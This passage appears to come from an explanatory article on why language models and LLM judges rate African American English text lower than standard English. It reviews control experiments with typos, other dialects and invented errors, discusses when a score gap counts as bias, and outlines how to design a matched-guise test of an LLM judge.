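| AAE and an equally unexpected dialect | AAE evokes the stereotype more | No difference | No difference |
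| AAE and text full of typos | AAE evokes the stereotype more | The less expected text does worse | The text with more departures does worse |
| An invented error, such as "he am" | No effect | Penalty | Penalty |
| Common slang, such as "gonna" | Depends on whom the model connects with it | Little effect | Penalty |
| Flawless but unusual standard English | No effect | Penalty | No effect |

More than one explanation can be true at once. This seems to be so for human listeners, who can think less of a speaker because of a stereotype or because the speech takes effort to understand.

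### Other dialects, typos and "he am"

Hofmann and colleagues ran several controls to rule out explanations other than stereotypes. They measured each text's stereotype strength, again using the 1933 adjectives.

| Material | Text | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Story passages | AAE | 0.029 |
| Story passages | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Story passages | Indian English | 0.006 |
| Tweets | AAE | 0.097 |
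| Tweets | SAE with random noise | 0.048 |
| Short phrases | "He am going" for "he is going" | −0.005 |

The story passages were 226 short texts that software had translated into each dialect. To make the noisy tweets, the researchers gave each word of the SAE versions a 25 percent chance of a random change, which could insert, delete or replace a word or a character. "He am" is a grammatical error that doesn't exist in AAE. Their argument runs as follows:

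1. If models were prejudiced against dialects in general, Appalachian and Indian English would evoke the stereotypes as strongly as AAE.
2. Both evoked them less strongly.
3. If models were prejudiced against any departure from SAE, text that departs further would evoke the stereotypes more strongly.
4. The noisy tweets depart further than the AAE tweets, as their higher perplexity shows (882 against 339 for GPT-2), yet they evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly.
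5. The stereotypes are therefore tied to AAE in particular.

They add that poor comprehension can't be the cause either, because the models predicted AAE much better than noise.

On average, the comparison with other dialects supports the stereotype explanation, but the results vary by model. In RoBERTa, Indian English evoked the stereotypes almost as strongly as AAE did (0.046 against 0.053). In T5, even the effect of AAE on these passages could have been due to chance. Some effect from Appalachian English would be consistent with the stereotype explanation, because the dialect shares forms such as *ain't* with AAE and its speakers face a similar stereotype of low intelligence.

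Later measurements by Yang are further evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause. Yang used a newer version of the translation software on the same kind of stories and compared the dialects' perplexity in recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Indian English had about 4.0 times the perplexity of SAE, AAE 3.1 times and Appalachian English 2.1 times. If the order was the same in the older models, Indian English was the least predictable of the three dialects but still evoked the weakest stereotypes.

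The weakest step is the assumption that all departures from Standard American English lie on a single scale measured by perplexity. A stray capital in the middle of a word is very surprising, but it suggests a typing error more than a lack of schooling. A model could react strongly to nonstandard grammar and weakly to typing errors without having any stereotype about African Americans.

The noise also produced about half the effect of AAE. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that random changes sometimes create AAE forms by accident, for example by deleting *is* or the *g* in *-ing*. This can't happen often, because the procedure deleted only about 4 percent of words and removed a character from another 4 percent, assuming all the kinds of change were equally likely. A more likely reason is that the 1933 list includes "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid", which a model might apply to anyone whose writing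 looks careless. The effect of AAE therefore seems to combine a general reaction to messy text with an additional reaction to AAE itself. Noise had about two thirds of the effect of AAE in GPT-2 but only a seventh in T5, so the share of each reaction depends on the model.

The best evidence for the stereotype explanation is that "he am" had no detectable effect, while habitual *be* did in similarly short phrases. "He am" is plainly nonstandard, without slang or typing errors, and both the noise and unfamiliarity explanations predict a penalty for it. But it is only one invented form, and some real AAE features, such as the missing *-s* in "she sing", also had little effect. Testing a dozen invented errors would be much better.

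All these controls used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so we don't know how GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would have responded to noise.

### German dialects and scrambled text

Bui and colleagues repeated the noise control with newer models. They scrambled standard German encyclopedia texts by giving each word a 50 percent chance of a random change, then had models assign adjectives to the writers of both versions. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against dialect writers than against writers of scrambled text. The difference was significant in every model for "careless" and "rural", and in most models for the other traits.

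The results for "careless" and "rural" favor stereotypes as the explanation. The first is surprising because a text with errors in half its words ought to look more careless than a correctly written dialect article. The second is hard to explain without a belief about who uses dialect, since typos don't suggest that a writer is from the countryside.

Comparing dialect texts with scrambled standard German doesn't fully rule out noise as the cause, because the dialect texts may depart further from standard German than the scrambled ones do. In Low German or North Frisian, most words in a sentence can differ from their standard counterparts, while the scrambling left about half of the words intact. A model that only counted nonstandard words might therefore penalize the dialect texts more. Ruling this out would require dialect and scrambled texts with the same number of changed words.

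### How predictability affects LLM judges

Research on LLM judges gives more support to the unfamiliarity explanation. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. The summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those the experts rated highest, and the summaries it rated low had higher perplexity than those the experts rated low. The LLM judges' ratings also fell as the perplexity of the original document rose, even though they were supposed to rate only the summary. The experts' ratings did not fall, so the drop can't be explained by harder documents leading to worse summaries.

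*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favored low-perplexity (more predictable) text more than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied judges that favor responses from models in their own family. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for same-family responses and −1.38 for others, or typical token probabilities of about 50 and 25 percent. Adjusting for predictability shrank the estimated family preference by 61 percent. The paper does not establish whether predictability causes the preference, because something else could make a response both more predictable and more highly rated.

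These experiments compared texts of different quality or from different models, so they show only that predictability could contribute to a dialect penalty. Two other results suggest that it isn't the main cause. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted AAE much better than small ones, but their stereotypes were just as strong. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave higher scores to languages whose text was less predictable, the reverse of what a general preference for predictable text would produce.

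### Wrong answers to questions in dialect

A model that misunderstands a text may rate the writer poorly without any prejudice. Tests with correct answers help separate these causes because they measure comprehension without asking the model to judge anyone.

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Average accuracy across the models tested fell from 59.7 percent on the SAE versions to 52.9 percent on the AAE versions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, fell less, from 89.2 to 86.6 percent.

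GPT-4o had one of the largest drops, from 83.2 to 71.6 percent, but about 80 percent of the drop came from the planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78 to 31 percent. When it was prompted to think step by step, its planning accuracy fell only from 76 to 66 percent, so it could evidently understand many of the AAE problems that it got wrong when it answered directly.

To test whether unfamiliarity explained the losses, Lin and colleagues added typos to the SAE problems until their perplexity matched that of the AAE versions. The two larger models in this test, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did worse on AAE, so something other than perplexity must contribute.

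Some of the performance gap between AAE and standard English prompts may come from specific misreadings. GPT-4o took an instruction beginning "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement and missed that it specified the function's name. Some rewrites may also be less precise than the originals. In one, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which Lin and colleagues treat as a conversational norm of AAE. Speakers of standard English also say "wrap it up", and the phrase gives a programmer less information. People and GPT-4o checked the rewrites for missing information, but the experiment did not include a comparison with casual standard English.

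Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to put multiple-choice questions from three tests into six English dialects. Singaporean English had the highest perplexity and generally the largest drops in accuracy, which fits the unfamiliarity explanation. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points on the three tests with Singaporean English, compared with 0.7 to 2.3 points with African American English (AAE).

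The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 20 percent, but these count only questions that the model answered correctly in Standard American English. By this measure, Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points in Singaporean English on a test covering 57 subjects. Its answers were unstable, but its accuracy on all the questions was 34.1 percent in both dialects, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

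Pan and colleagues also tested individual grammar rules on questions that the models had answered correctly in SAE. Three rules each accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss wherever they applied: replacing "there is" with "it is", dropping "is" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". "Y'all" is neither rare nor hard to understand, so its effect fits the noise explanation better than the unfamiliarity one. Part of the effect could also come from the same instability, since any change to a question can turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer.

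Understanding a dialect also doesn't make a model treat it like the standard variety. De Timmerman and colleagues had models continue conversations between speakers of African American English (AAE). Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best of these models at detecting AAE grammar, but it used the least AAE in its continuations.

### Loss, gradients and accuracy

Yang compared AAE with several kinds of noise in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were a revised, multiple-choice version of the problems that Lin and colleagues had collected. Prediction loss, the average negative natural log probability of a token, was about 0.56 nats higher for AAE than for SAE, so the typical token in an AAE problem had a probability about 43 percent lower than in the SAE version. AAE was clearly less predictable for these models, as the unfamiliarity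 explanation requires, but the loss doesn't measure how a model judges a speaker.

Yang also compared gradients, the directions in which training on each text would change the model's parameters. Two texts that teach a model the same thing should have similar gradients. In the table, a similarity of 1 means that a text's gradient has the same direction as that of the SAE original. The perplexities are relative to SAE.

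| Text compared with an SAE problem | Relative perplexity | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | – | 0.57 |
| Same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Same problem, random characters inserted at a 5% rate | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| Same problem in AAE | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Same problem in random capitals | 1.41 | 0.34 |
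| Same problem in alternating capitals | 0.92 | 0.29 |

When a problem was written in African American English, its gradient was less similar to the original's than the gradient of an unrelated problem in Standard American English was. It differed from the original's gradient about as much as the gradient of a version missing 15 percent of its characters did. Yang concludes that dialect content is harder for models to learn from.

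The gradients don't quite show that. They reflect everything the model would learn from predicting the text, including its spelling and grammar. A fair model would still learn different things about word forms from "they be running" and "they usually run". Writing a problem in alternating capitals, LiKe ThIs, changes the gradient more than AAE does, although the words stay the same. The result fits the noise explanation in that models process AAE as a large change of surface form, but it isn't evidence for or against prejudice.

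The perplexities should also be interpreted with care, because they are averages per token and unusual text breaks into more tokens. By this measure, Khmer translations were much more predictable to the models than the English originals, which can't mean that the models are better at Khmer. Typos also break words into more tokens, so the average probably understates how surprising a text with typos is as a whole. This makes it more notable that noisy text reduces the models' performance less than AAE does.

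African American English (AAE) lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while the noise and translation conditions lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Deleting 15 percent of characters raised perplexity more than AAE did but lowered accuracy less, so neither perplexity nor the amount of visible noise can explain the whole loss under AAE.

The lower scores on AAE problems could also come from the rewriting itself rather than from stereotypes. An AAE speaker reworded each problem and rearranged its sentences, whereas character noise leaves every word in its place. Machine translation changes all the words but usually follows the original closely. Rewriting by hand might lower scores by a point or two in any dialect, and a casual rewrite in SAE would show by how much. Stereotypes could still play a part. Language models imitate the documents they were trained on, so they might continue an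 AAE problem with the weaker answer they associate with its writer. Nobody has tested this directly.

Yang ruled out one simple technical cause, the way models split words into tokens. Models split "buildin'" into more pieces than "building", so AAE takes slightly more tokens per word. When Yang made the models process all text one character at a time, the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four. The dialect was still easy to identify from the models' internal activity, which means they represent it however the words are split.

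The gap remains in much stronger models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1 percent of the SAE problems correctly and 88.0 percent of the AAE ones.

### Typos that make a judge take sides

Noise can push verdicts in one direction even when a model isn't judging the writer. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested judges that look for social bias in text. Each of 3,822 responses answered a question about two named people, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The judge decided whether the response supported one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added noise and counted how often the judge changed its own verdict. These are the results with typos in about 30 percent of words:

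| Judge | Neutral to committed | Committed to neutral | All changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 4.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B changed about 11 percent of its neutral verdicts and 0.1 percent of its committed ones. It started with somewhat more neutral verdicts than committed ones, but this hardly affects the comparison. The pattern held when the researchers grouped the responses by the 42 underlying questions.

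Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in a whole response to see that it is neutral, but can infer a side from a fragment. A typical neutral response says that there is no information about a named person's stamina. If typos obscure "no information", the judge can still read the name and the trait. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may also just be matching a damaged name to the closest option. They didn't check whether the newly chosen person was the one a stereotype would suggest, so their results are stronger evidence that the judge decides too early than that it reads stereotypes into the response.

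The experiment favors the noise explanation for weak judges, though unfamiliarity could produce the same pattern because typos are also unexpected. Either way, if typos alone can move 240 verdicts one way and 2 the other, a consistent shift between SAE and AAE isn't enough to show that a small model is prejudiced.

Ryu and colleagues also compared slang with particles from other varieties of English. One condition used social media spellings and ended some sentences with "lol" or "idk". The other replaced these endings with particles such as *lah* from Singapore, *yaar* from India and *abi* from West Africa. Llama-3.1-8B changed 10.6 percent of its verdicts with the slang endings and 12.0 percent with the particles, and the other judges reacted about equally to both. The researchers conclude that the judges react to the departure from edited English, regardless of the particular words used.

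This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both conditions kept the same altered spellings in the rest of the text, such as "u" for "you" and "da" for "the". Most of the noise was therefore identical, which made similar results likely whatever effect the endings had. "Da" is also a common spelling of a dialect pronunciation, so even the slang condition contains some dialect. Adding only the particles to clean sentences would test the claim. The researchers deliberately left out dialect grammar, so the experiment can't show how the judges would react to AAE.

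GPT-5.4 changed about 2 percent of its verdicts under every kind of noise, and typos did not shift its verdicts significantly in either direction. If other strong models are as stable, noise is unlikely to cause any large dialect penalty they still show. GPT-5.5 lost three points on AAE problems, a hint that dialect still causes difficulty when typos mostly no longer do, but the two results come from different models and tasks.

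### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful test of existing models would have them rate the writers of several versions of the same text: AAE, casual SAE, another dialect, SAE with typos, and an invented dialect with consistent rules that nobody speaks. The versions would need to match in the number of words changed and in total surprise (the summed negative log probability of the text). If models react to unfamiliarity or noise, the matched versions should lower the ratings about equally. If they have learned a stereotype, the ratings for AAE should differ from the rest.

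The ratings should also cover traits for which the explanations lead to different predictions. Messy writing might make anyone seem careless or uneducated, but it gives no reason to think the writer is musical or religious, two other traits on the 1933 list. If AAE raised the ratings for all four traits, and typos raised only those for "careless" and "uneducated", that would be strong evidence of a stereotype. Averaging over the whole list hides this difference.

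Researchers could test cause and effect more directly by training two copies of a small model on the same neutral texts in an invented dialect. One copy would also get standard English passages that describe the dialect's speakers as lazy, and the other would get the same passages about an unrelated group. The dialect would be equally familiar to both copies and equally far from edited English, so if only the first copy rated its speakers as lazy, the descriptions must be the cause. A third copy, trained without the dialect, would show how much unfamiliarity adds. The experiment could show that models can learn a stereotype about a dialect from what others write about its speakers, but not how much of the penalty for AAE in GPT-5 or Claude arose that way.

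## When a difference in score counts as bias

Knowing why a model gives AAE a lower score would not settle whether it is unfair. Peters, in *The Philosophical Debate on Linguistic Bias*, counts a negative reaction to someone's language as bias only when the language should be irrelevant to the judgment, regardless of whether the reaction comes from a stereotype or from the effort of processing unfamiliar wording. But an emergency call service may be justified in turning down an applicant whom callers would struggle to understand.

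Tests of language models usually rely on an argument that the dialect is irrelevant:

1. The SAE and AAE versions of a text mean the same thing.
2. The question is about that meaning, or about a trait of the writer that the form of the text does not reveal.
3. The two versions should therefore get the same score.
4. So if the scores differ, the model is biased.

Törnberg describes the paired texts as identical in propositional content and writes that there is "no linguistic basis" for marking AAE down on professional tone or perceived education. This argument works well for some questions and badly for others.

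### Same facts, different meanings

Two sentences have the same propositional content if the same facts would make both of them true. "Your request was declined" and "they said no, sorry" can describe the same decision, but the second also expresses sympathy, so a model that rates it as friendlier isn't making a mistake. Craft, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Language and Discrimination*, describe people as no less skilled at picking up social cues like this than at decoding the language itself.

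Habitual *be* in African American English (AAE) has no exact one-word equivalent in standard English. "Always" is too strong, and even "usually" suggests more than half the time, whereas habitual *be* can describe something that happens only now and then. A translation into standard English therefore has to add or lose some meaning. When *be* becomes *is*, the AAE version is more informative, so a judge who cared only about precision would sometimes have a reason to prefer it.

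Mismatches like these can explain a gap in scores only if they mostly run in one direction and are relevant to the question. Whether a bus is often or usually late has no bearing on the intelligence of the person complaining about it. Casual wording is a bigger concern because it often accompanies AAE in test materials and affects how friendly or angry a text sounds. The first step of the argument is therefore safer for questions about intelligence than for questions about mood.

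### Professional tone

The argument from the regularity of AAE grammar is weakest for professional tone, where Törnberg's 19 models showed the largest gap. Professional tone is a question of form, and whether a form counts as professional depends on what people at work expect, as it does with clothes, rather than on whether its grammar is regular.

Asking a model whether a text is professional can mean two things. It can mean asking whether most American employers would consider the text professional, in which case "no" could be the correct answer for a text in African American English. It can also mean asking whether this is an acceptable way to write at work, and then "no" endorses the employers' preference. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which question the model is answering.

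Some evidence suggests that people use "professional" partly to mean prestigious. *The complexities of linguistic discrimination* (Drożdżowicz and Peled, 2024) describes an experiment by Robson and Braber in which members of the public heard a defense lawyer's closing speech in several English accents. The speaker with the prestige accent, Received Pronunciation, scored highly on professionalism, intelligence and confidence. On average, listeners thought the speaker with a West Midlands accent was unlikely to have these qualities. The speakers were different men, so some may have sounded more assured for reasons other than accent, but an accent by itself has nothing to do with how well a lawyer has prepared a case.

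If models learned the word "professional" from people who don't apply it to certain dialects, a low score for professional tone may accurately reflect an unfair convention. A company that rejects applicants with low scores is enforcing that convention, even if the scores are accurate.

### Guessing from a dialect

Even when two texts mean the same thing, they may not warrant the same score, because they may be different evidence about the people who wrote them. If AAE writers are less likely to have attended university, perhaps because they had fewer opportunities to, a good guesser who knows nothing else about a writer should estimate a lower chance of attendance when the text is in AAE.

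The correlation between dialect and education may be much smaller than the gap in a model's answers. Suppose that 52 of every 100 people who write a certain kind of message in Standard American English (SAE) went to university, and 48 of every 100 who write it in African American English (AAE). A model that has to answer yes or no to whether each writer went to university will get the most answers right by saying yes for every SAE writer and no for every AAE writer. Its answers then differ by 100 percentage points between the groups, although the real difference is four. If the groups are the same size, it will be right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it says yes for everyone. But it will be wrong about all 48 AAE writers who went to university and about none of the 52 SAE writers who did.

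Anyone who defends a model this way therefore needs to know how strong the correlation is in the kind of text in question. Törnberg's introductions can't be used to measure it, because they have no real writers to ask. The correlation may also be weaker in writing than people expect, since many AAE speakers switch between dialects.

The defense that dialect is linked with schooling is even weaker when the model has more information about the applicant. Once an application lists a degree, the applicant's dialect adds almost no evidence about whether they have one. A link with schooling also wouldn't justify a lower rating for intelligence, because people learn their first dialect from whoever is around them as children.

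A moral objection also applies, even to accurate guesses. Drożdżowicz and Peled start from a definition of discrimination as wrongfully disadvantaging people because they belong to a salient social group. Denying an AAE-speaking graduate an interview because other AAE speakers have fewer degrees seems to fit that definition, since people are owed a judgment based on their own record.

Every selection method generalizes, and preferring graduates also judges people by a group they belong to. But a degree is something the applicant did, and it is usually more relevant to the job than dialect is. The objection to judging people by their group seems right for a dialect that someone grew up with. It is weaker when a person who could easily write formally sends in a sloppy application, because that was a choice.

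Deciding whether a difference in score counts as bias doesn't require deciding whether a model has attitudes. Drożdżowicz and Peled distinguish direct discrimination, which usually involves an aim to disadvantage a group, from indirect discrimination, which involves no aim, bias or indifference. They focus mainly on the direct kind, but the concept of indirect discrimination is easier to apply to software.

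### What the score is for

Educational testing offers a more practical way to decide when language matters. A construct is what a test is supposed to measure, such as knowledge of history. Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of score differences that reliably comes from something else. As Messick explains in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), a knowledge test with needlessly difficult reading passages gives weak readers scores that understate their knowledge.

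Whether a skill is relevant depends on how the score is used. If employers use the same test to select people for a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, Messick counts the reading demands as relevant. Validity in this sense is a property of how a score is interpreted, so the same score can be a fair measure of one thing and an unfair measure of another. The testing organization ETS likewise considers a definition of fairness based on validity the most useful one for test developers.

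Messick also describes the opposite error, in which something irrelevant makes a test too easy for some people. For example, polished prose might hide a weak argument. A score gap between matched texts doesn't show whether the AAE score is too low or the SAE score is too high.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, show that what a scorer should ignore depends on what the test measures. Their test is meant to measure skills like collaboration. It presents students with a situation, such as two friends who disagree about the schedule for a group project, and asks what the people involved should do. Spelling, grammar and sophisticated wording would count in a writing test, but Walsh and Ivan treat them as irrelevant here.

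Walsh and Ivan's scoring system used GPT-5-series models to identify relevant behavior in an answer and a separate statistical model to turn that into a score from 1 to 5. On 545 answers, random edits to 30 percent of the characters lowered the average only from 3.11 to 2.98. Rewriting the answers from about a tenth-grade reading level to a third-grade level lowered it to 2.89. The simplest versions were also about 12 words shorter, so lost content may account for some of that drop. Walsh and Ivan contrast these results with earlier research in which spelling errors greatly affected human raters' scores.

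The researchers work for the company that administers the test, and they did not try dialect or slang. Their results show that a model-based scorer can come close to ignoring surface form when the construct excludes it. They don't settle what the construct should include. The test is also meant to measure clear communication, and at some point bad spelling makes an answer unclear.

### Equality, agreement and accuracy

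In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner discuss how several definitions of fairness might apply to automated scoring. For dialect, researchers mostly have three standards to choose from, and an unfair model could meet any one of them.

| Standard | What it compares | Unfair model that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Scores for two matched texts | One that misses a real difference in meaning |
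| Human agreement | The model's score and human raters' scores | One that copies the raters' prejudice |
| Accuracy | The model's judgment and a fact about the writer | One that guesses from dialect and is usually right |

Automated essay scoring is usually judged by how well it agrees with human raters. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Liu, Qi and Lu tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to score English essays, using essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than human raters toward all four groups, especially the German speakers, and it met ETS's reliability thresholds only for the Spanish speakers. By this standard, the German speakers had an unfair advantage. But if the human raters were too harsh on them, the model's scores were better, and we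 can't tell whether that happened by comparing the two sets of scores.

High overall agreement can also hide differences between groups. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), a model scored essays more accurately when it could correctly identify the writer's first-language background, but its scores were also more biased. The essays that revealed the writer's background may have contained more second-language features, so the result doesn't prove that recognizing the background caused the bias.

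Törnberg doubts that checking a model's labels against a small sample of human labels would expose dialect effects. One reason to agree is that the human labelers may share the model's preferences.

Better data won't resolve the conflict between equality and accuracy. Any fact about a writer is the same for two versions of their text, so an accurate judge would score both versions equally. But real applicants who write in AAE and SAE are different people, and if the two groups differ on average, the model that makes the fewest mistakes across all applicants may be one that scores matched texts differently, as in the university example. Choosing between the standards then means deciding whether fewer mistakes overall justify concentrating them on one group.

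### Four texts under the three standards

A student who answers a math question with "U gotta subtract 5 from both sides" has the algebra right. Slang might be more common among weaker students, but the grader can see the work and has little left to guess. The answer deserves full marks by the standards of equality and accuracy, but might not by human agreement if the teachers who supplied the reference marks dislike slang. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives the language demands of a math test as an example of a barrier that is unfair to some students. Messick notes that communicating mathematical ideas can be part of a broader construct that educators call mathematical power, but this student has communicated the idea.

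Whether a difference in score between a formal and a casual cover letter counts as bias depends on the job. If the work consists of writing formal letters to clients, the cover letter is a sample of that work, and equal scores would ignore relevant evidence. For a warehouse job, the difference in formality would be irrelevant. Agreement with recruiters is a poor standard for either job, because accents affect people's hiring decisions. Accuracy at predicting later job performance can also reduce to agreement with people, because performance ratings usually come from supervisors, who may hold the dialect against the employee too.

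In a witness statement, the African American English (AAE) sentence "He be outside my building" means that a man is regularly there, while "He is outside my building" means that he is there now. A model that gives both the same score for urgency has misread one of them. The AAE sentence should instead be compared with one that means the same thing, such as "He's often outside my building". Those two should get equal credibility ratings, because dialect has no bearing on whether the witness is telling the truth. Agreement with human raters is an especially unreliable standard here, because even certified court reporters in Philadelphia often misunderstood AAE. Accuracy would be the best standard, but it requires knowing what happened, which is seldom possible outside a staged experiment.

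If an essay is marked for style and the rubric asks for formal standard English, an AAE version can fairly score lower. The test for bias is then whether equally serious departures from the standard are penalized equally. The raters in Georgia who were harsher on AAE features than on second-language errors fail that test. Agreement with human raters is a better standard for style than for algebra, because style is partly a matter of convention, but only if the raters are consistent. An AAE essay is weak evidence that a student can't write formal SAE unless the instructions clearly asked for it. Style also shouldn't affect a mark for reasoning. The open models broke their grading instructions when they took points off an essay that had been rewritten in a casual style with its argument intact.

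### The critique of "appropriate" language

A common view in education is that all dialects are legitimate but that the standard one is appropriate at school and at work. The educator Lisa Delpit argues on practical grounds that teachers should respect AAE, explicitly teach the "codes of power", including standard English, and tell students how arbitrary those codes are. Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, object that this approach puts the burden on the speaker, when much of the problem lies with the listener. They argue that white listeners, or anyone who has adopted the same way of listening, can hear racialized speakers as deficient whatever they say.

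One of their examples is a teacher at a mostly African American high school who wanted students to stop saying "he was" and "she was", which are standard. H. Samy Alim, the linguist interviewing the teacher, suggested that the teacher meant "they was". The teacher agreed, then complained that the students thought "she was" was correct. Another example is Estela, a Mexican American doctoral student in Spanish literature. Some of her professors described her Spanish as limited, but they could give few details, and most agreed that her written work was quite competent.

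Individual cases can't show how common this is. The evidence so far suggests that models reading text respond more to the form of the language than to the writer's race. In Törnberg's study, Black names barely lowered scores for professional tone when the introduction was in SAE, but AAE lowered them enormously. An AAE speaker who switched to SAE would probably avoid most of that penalty, as Delpit's advice implies. But a first name is a weak signal of race, and human listeners may behave more as Flores and Rosa describe. The professor in the alibi experiment spoke SAE and still received low estimates of his education.

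Even if switching works, it is harder for some people than others. Peters points to research arguing that everyone has to learn academic English, native speakers included. That is true of its vocabulary and organization, but children who grow up with SAE already know the grammar, so the same standard can be much easier for them to meet.

Messick distinguishes harm caused by a faulty test from harm caused by accurately measuring a real difference, and treats the second as a problem of social policy. Harm from an accurate score for formal standard English would be of the second kind. Flores and Rosa's argument implies that the unfairness can enter earlier, when an institution chooses to measure formal standard English. This criticism is strongest when an employer screens for "professional tone" without having shown that the job requires it, and weakest in a course whose stated purpose is to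 teach formal writing.

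## Designing and reading a matched-guise test of a model

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to score answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, and wants to know whether the judge scores answers in African American English (AAE) lower than the same answers in Standard American English (SAE). Dialect has no bearing on accuracy, so a real gap would be hard to defend. To test for a gap, the company needs pairs of answers that differ in dialect and little else, and enough pairs to rule out chance. All scores in this example are invented.

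### Four versions of each answer

The company begins with 40 everyday questions on topics such as gardening and car repairs. AAE speakers should write the AAE answers, because software can produce sentences that no speaker would. How artificial AAE would distort the result is also hard to predict. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which artificial AAE understated the effects of real dialect, but reward models preferred SAE more consistently when software, rather than people, had written the AAE. Real tweets would be unsuitable too, because this judge scores explanations, not social media posts.

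Translated text often sounds stiff, and a judge may mark it down for that alone. Writers should therefore start in AAE and translate into SAE for half the questions, and do the reverse for the other half. It also helps to have ten people write four answers each. If one person wrote all 40, the company could not tell the effect of the dialect from the effect of that person's habits.

Because the AAE in earlier experiments was mostly casual, each answer also needs a formal and a casual version in both dialects. Here are four answers to "Why do my tomato plants droop?", with the judge's average score for each version across all 40 questions:

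| Version | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formal SAE | The plants usually wilt at noon because the roots are not receiving sufficient water. | 7.4 |
| Casual SAE | They usually droop around noon 'cause the roots aren't getting enough water. | 7.0 |
| Formal AAE | The plants be wilting at noon because the roots not receiving sufficient water. | 7.1 |
| Casual AAE | They be drooping around noon 'cause the roots not getting enough water. | 6.7 |

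The AAE versions score 0.3 points lower at both levels of formality, and the casual versions score 0.4 points lower in both dialects. Researchers who tested only the formal SAE and casual AAE versions would find a gap of 0.7 points and attribute all of it to dialect.

Formal AAE is the hardest of the four to write. If it reads like a parody, the judge may be reacting to the odd mixture, so AAE speakers should confirm that each version is something a person might write. Some answers may have no natural formal AAE version, and it is better to drop those questions than to write an unnatural one.

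### Checking meaning and formality

One way to check that a translation kept its meaning is to translate it back. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used Gemini 3 Flash to translate each AAE tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. On an automatic measure, the average similarity between the original and the back-translation was 0.95 out of 1. This is reassuring but indirect evidence that the SAE text kept the meaning, because the measure compares only the two AAE texts and not the SAE text that the test would use.

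Three native speakers, all members of the research team, also checked 2,000 of the examples. The abstract reports 91.3 percent "semantic agreement", the share of examples on which all three gave the same verdict about whether the meaning matched. This figure includes any pairs that all three judged not to match, so it is not the share of pairs that kept their meaning.

The company should measure that share directly. People who each see only one version of an answer can list its facts and advice, and the company can keep the questions whose lists match. It should do this before the judge scores anything, so that nobody can drop a pair because of its result.

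The formal and casual versions also need checking, and one option is to have a model do it. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings with a fluent speaker's on 30 texts in each of four languages. The correlation was 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Two people's ratings of the same texts correlated at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew, so in English the model agreed with the speaker almost as well as a second person did. But 30 texts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.64 for Russian and from 0.56 to 0.88 for English.

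The model's ratings also depended somewhat on the prompt's wording. When Kialy and colleagues reworded the prompt in two ways, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.77, although the ratings of 89 percent of the texts changed by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They did not test AAE, where a model rater could mislead the company even if it agreed well with people on SAE. If the rater treats *be wilting* as informal because of its grammar, it will rate the formal AAE answer as too casual. To raise that rating, a writer would have to use stiffer vocabulary than the SAE version has, and the two would no longer match. AAE speakers should make this judgment, with instructions to rate word choice and tone separately from grammar.

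### Typos, a second dialect and the same text twice

A gap between SAE and AAE doesn't show that the judge reacts to AAE in particular, since older models also responded to random noise in earlier controls. The company therefore needs an SAE version with typos. Ryu and colleagues create typos by picking words of at least three letters at random and, in each, swapping two letters, deleting one or replacing one with its neighbor on the keyboard. They consider typos in 30 percent of words realistic, citing a finding that about a quarter of the words in students' text messages depart from standard spelling.

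In one study, a noise setting of 30 percent altered from 16 to 47 percent of the tokens, depending on the kind of noise. So the company should count the words that differ between the SAE and AAE versions of each answer, then put typos in that many words of the SAE version. The typos must leave numbers and key terms alone, because a misspelled dosage can make a correct answer wrong.

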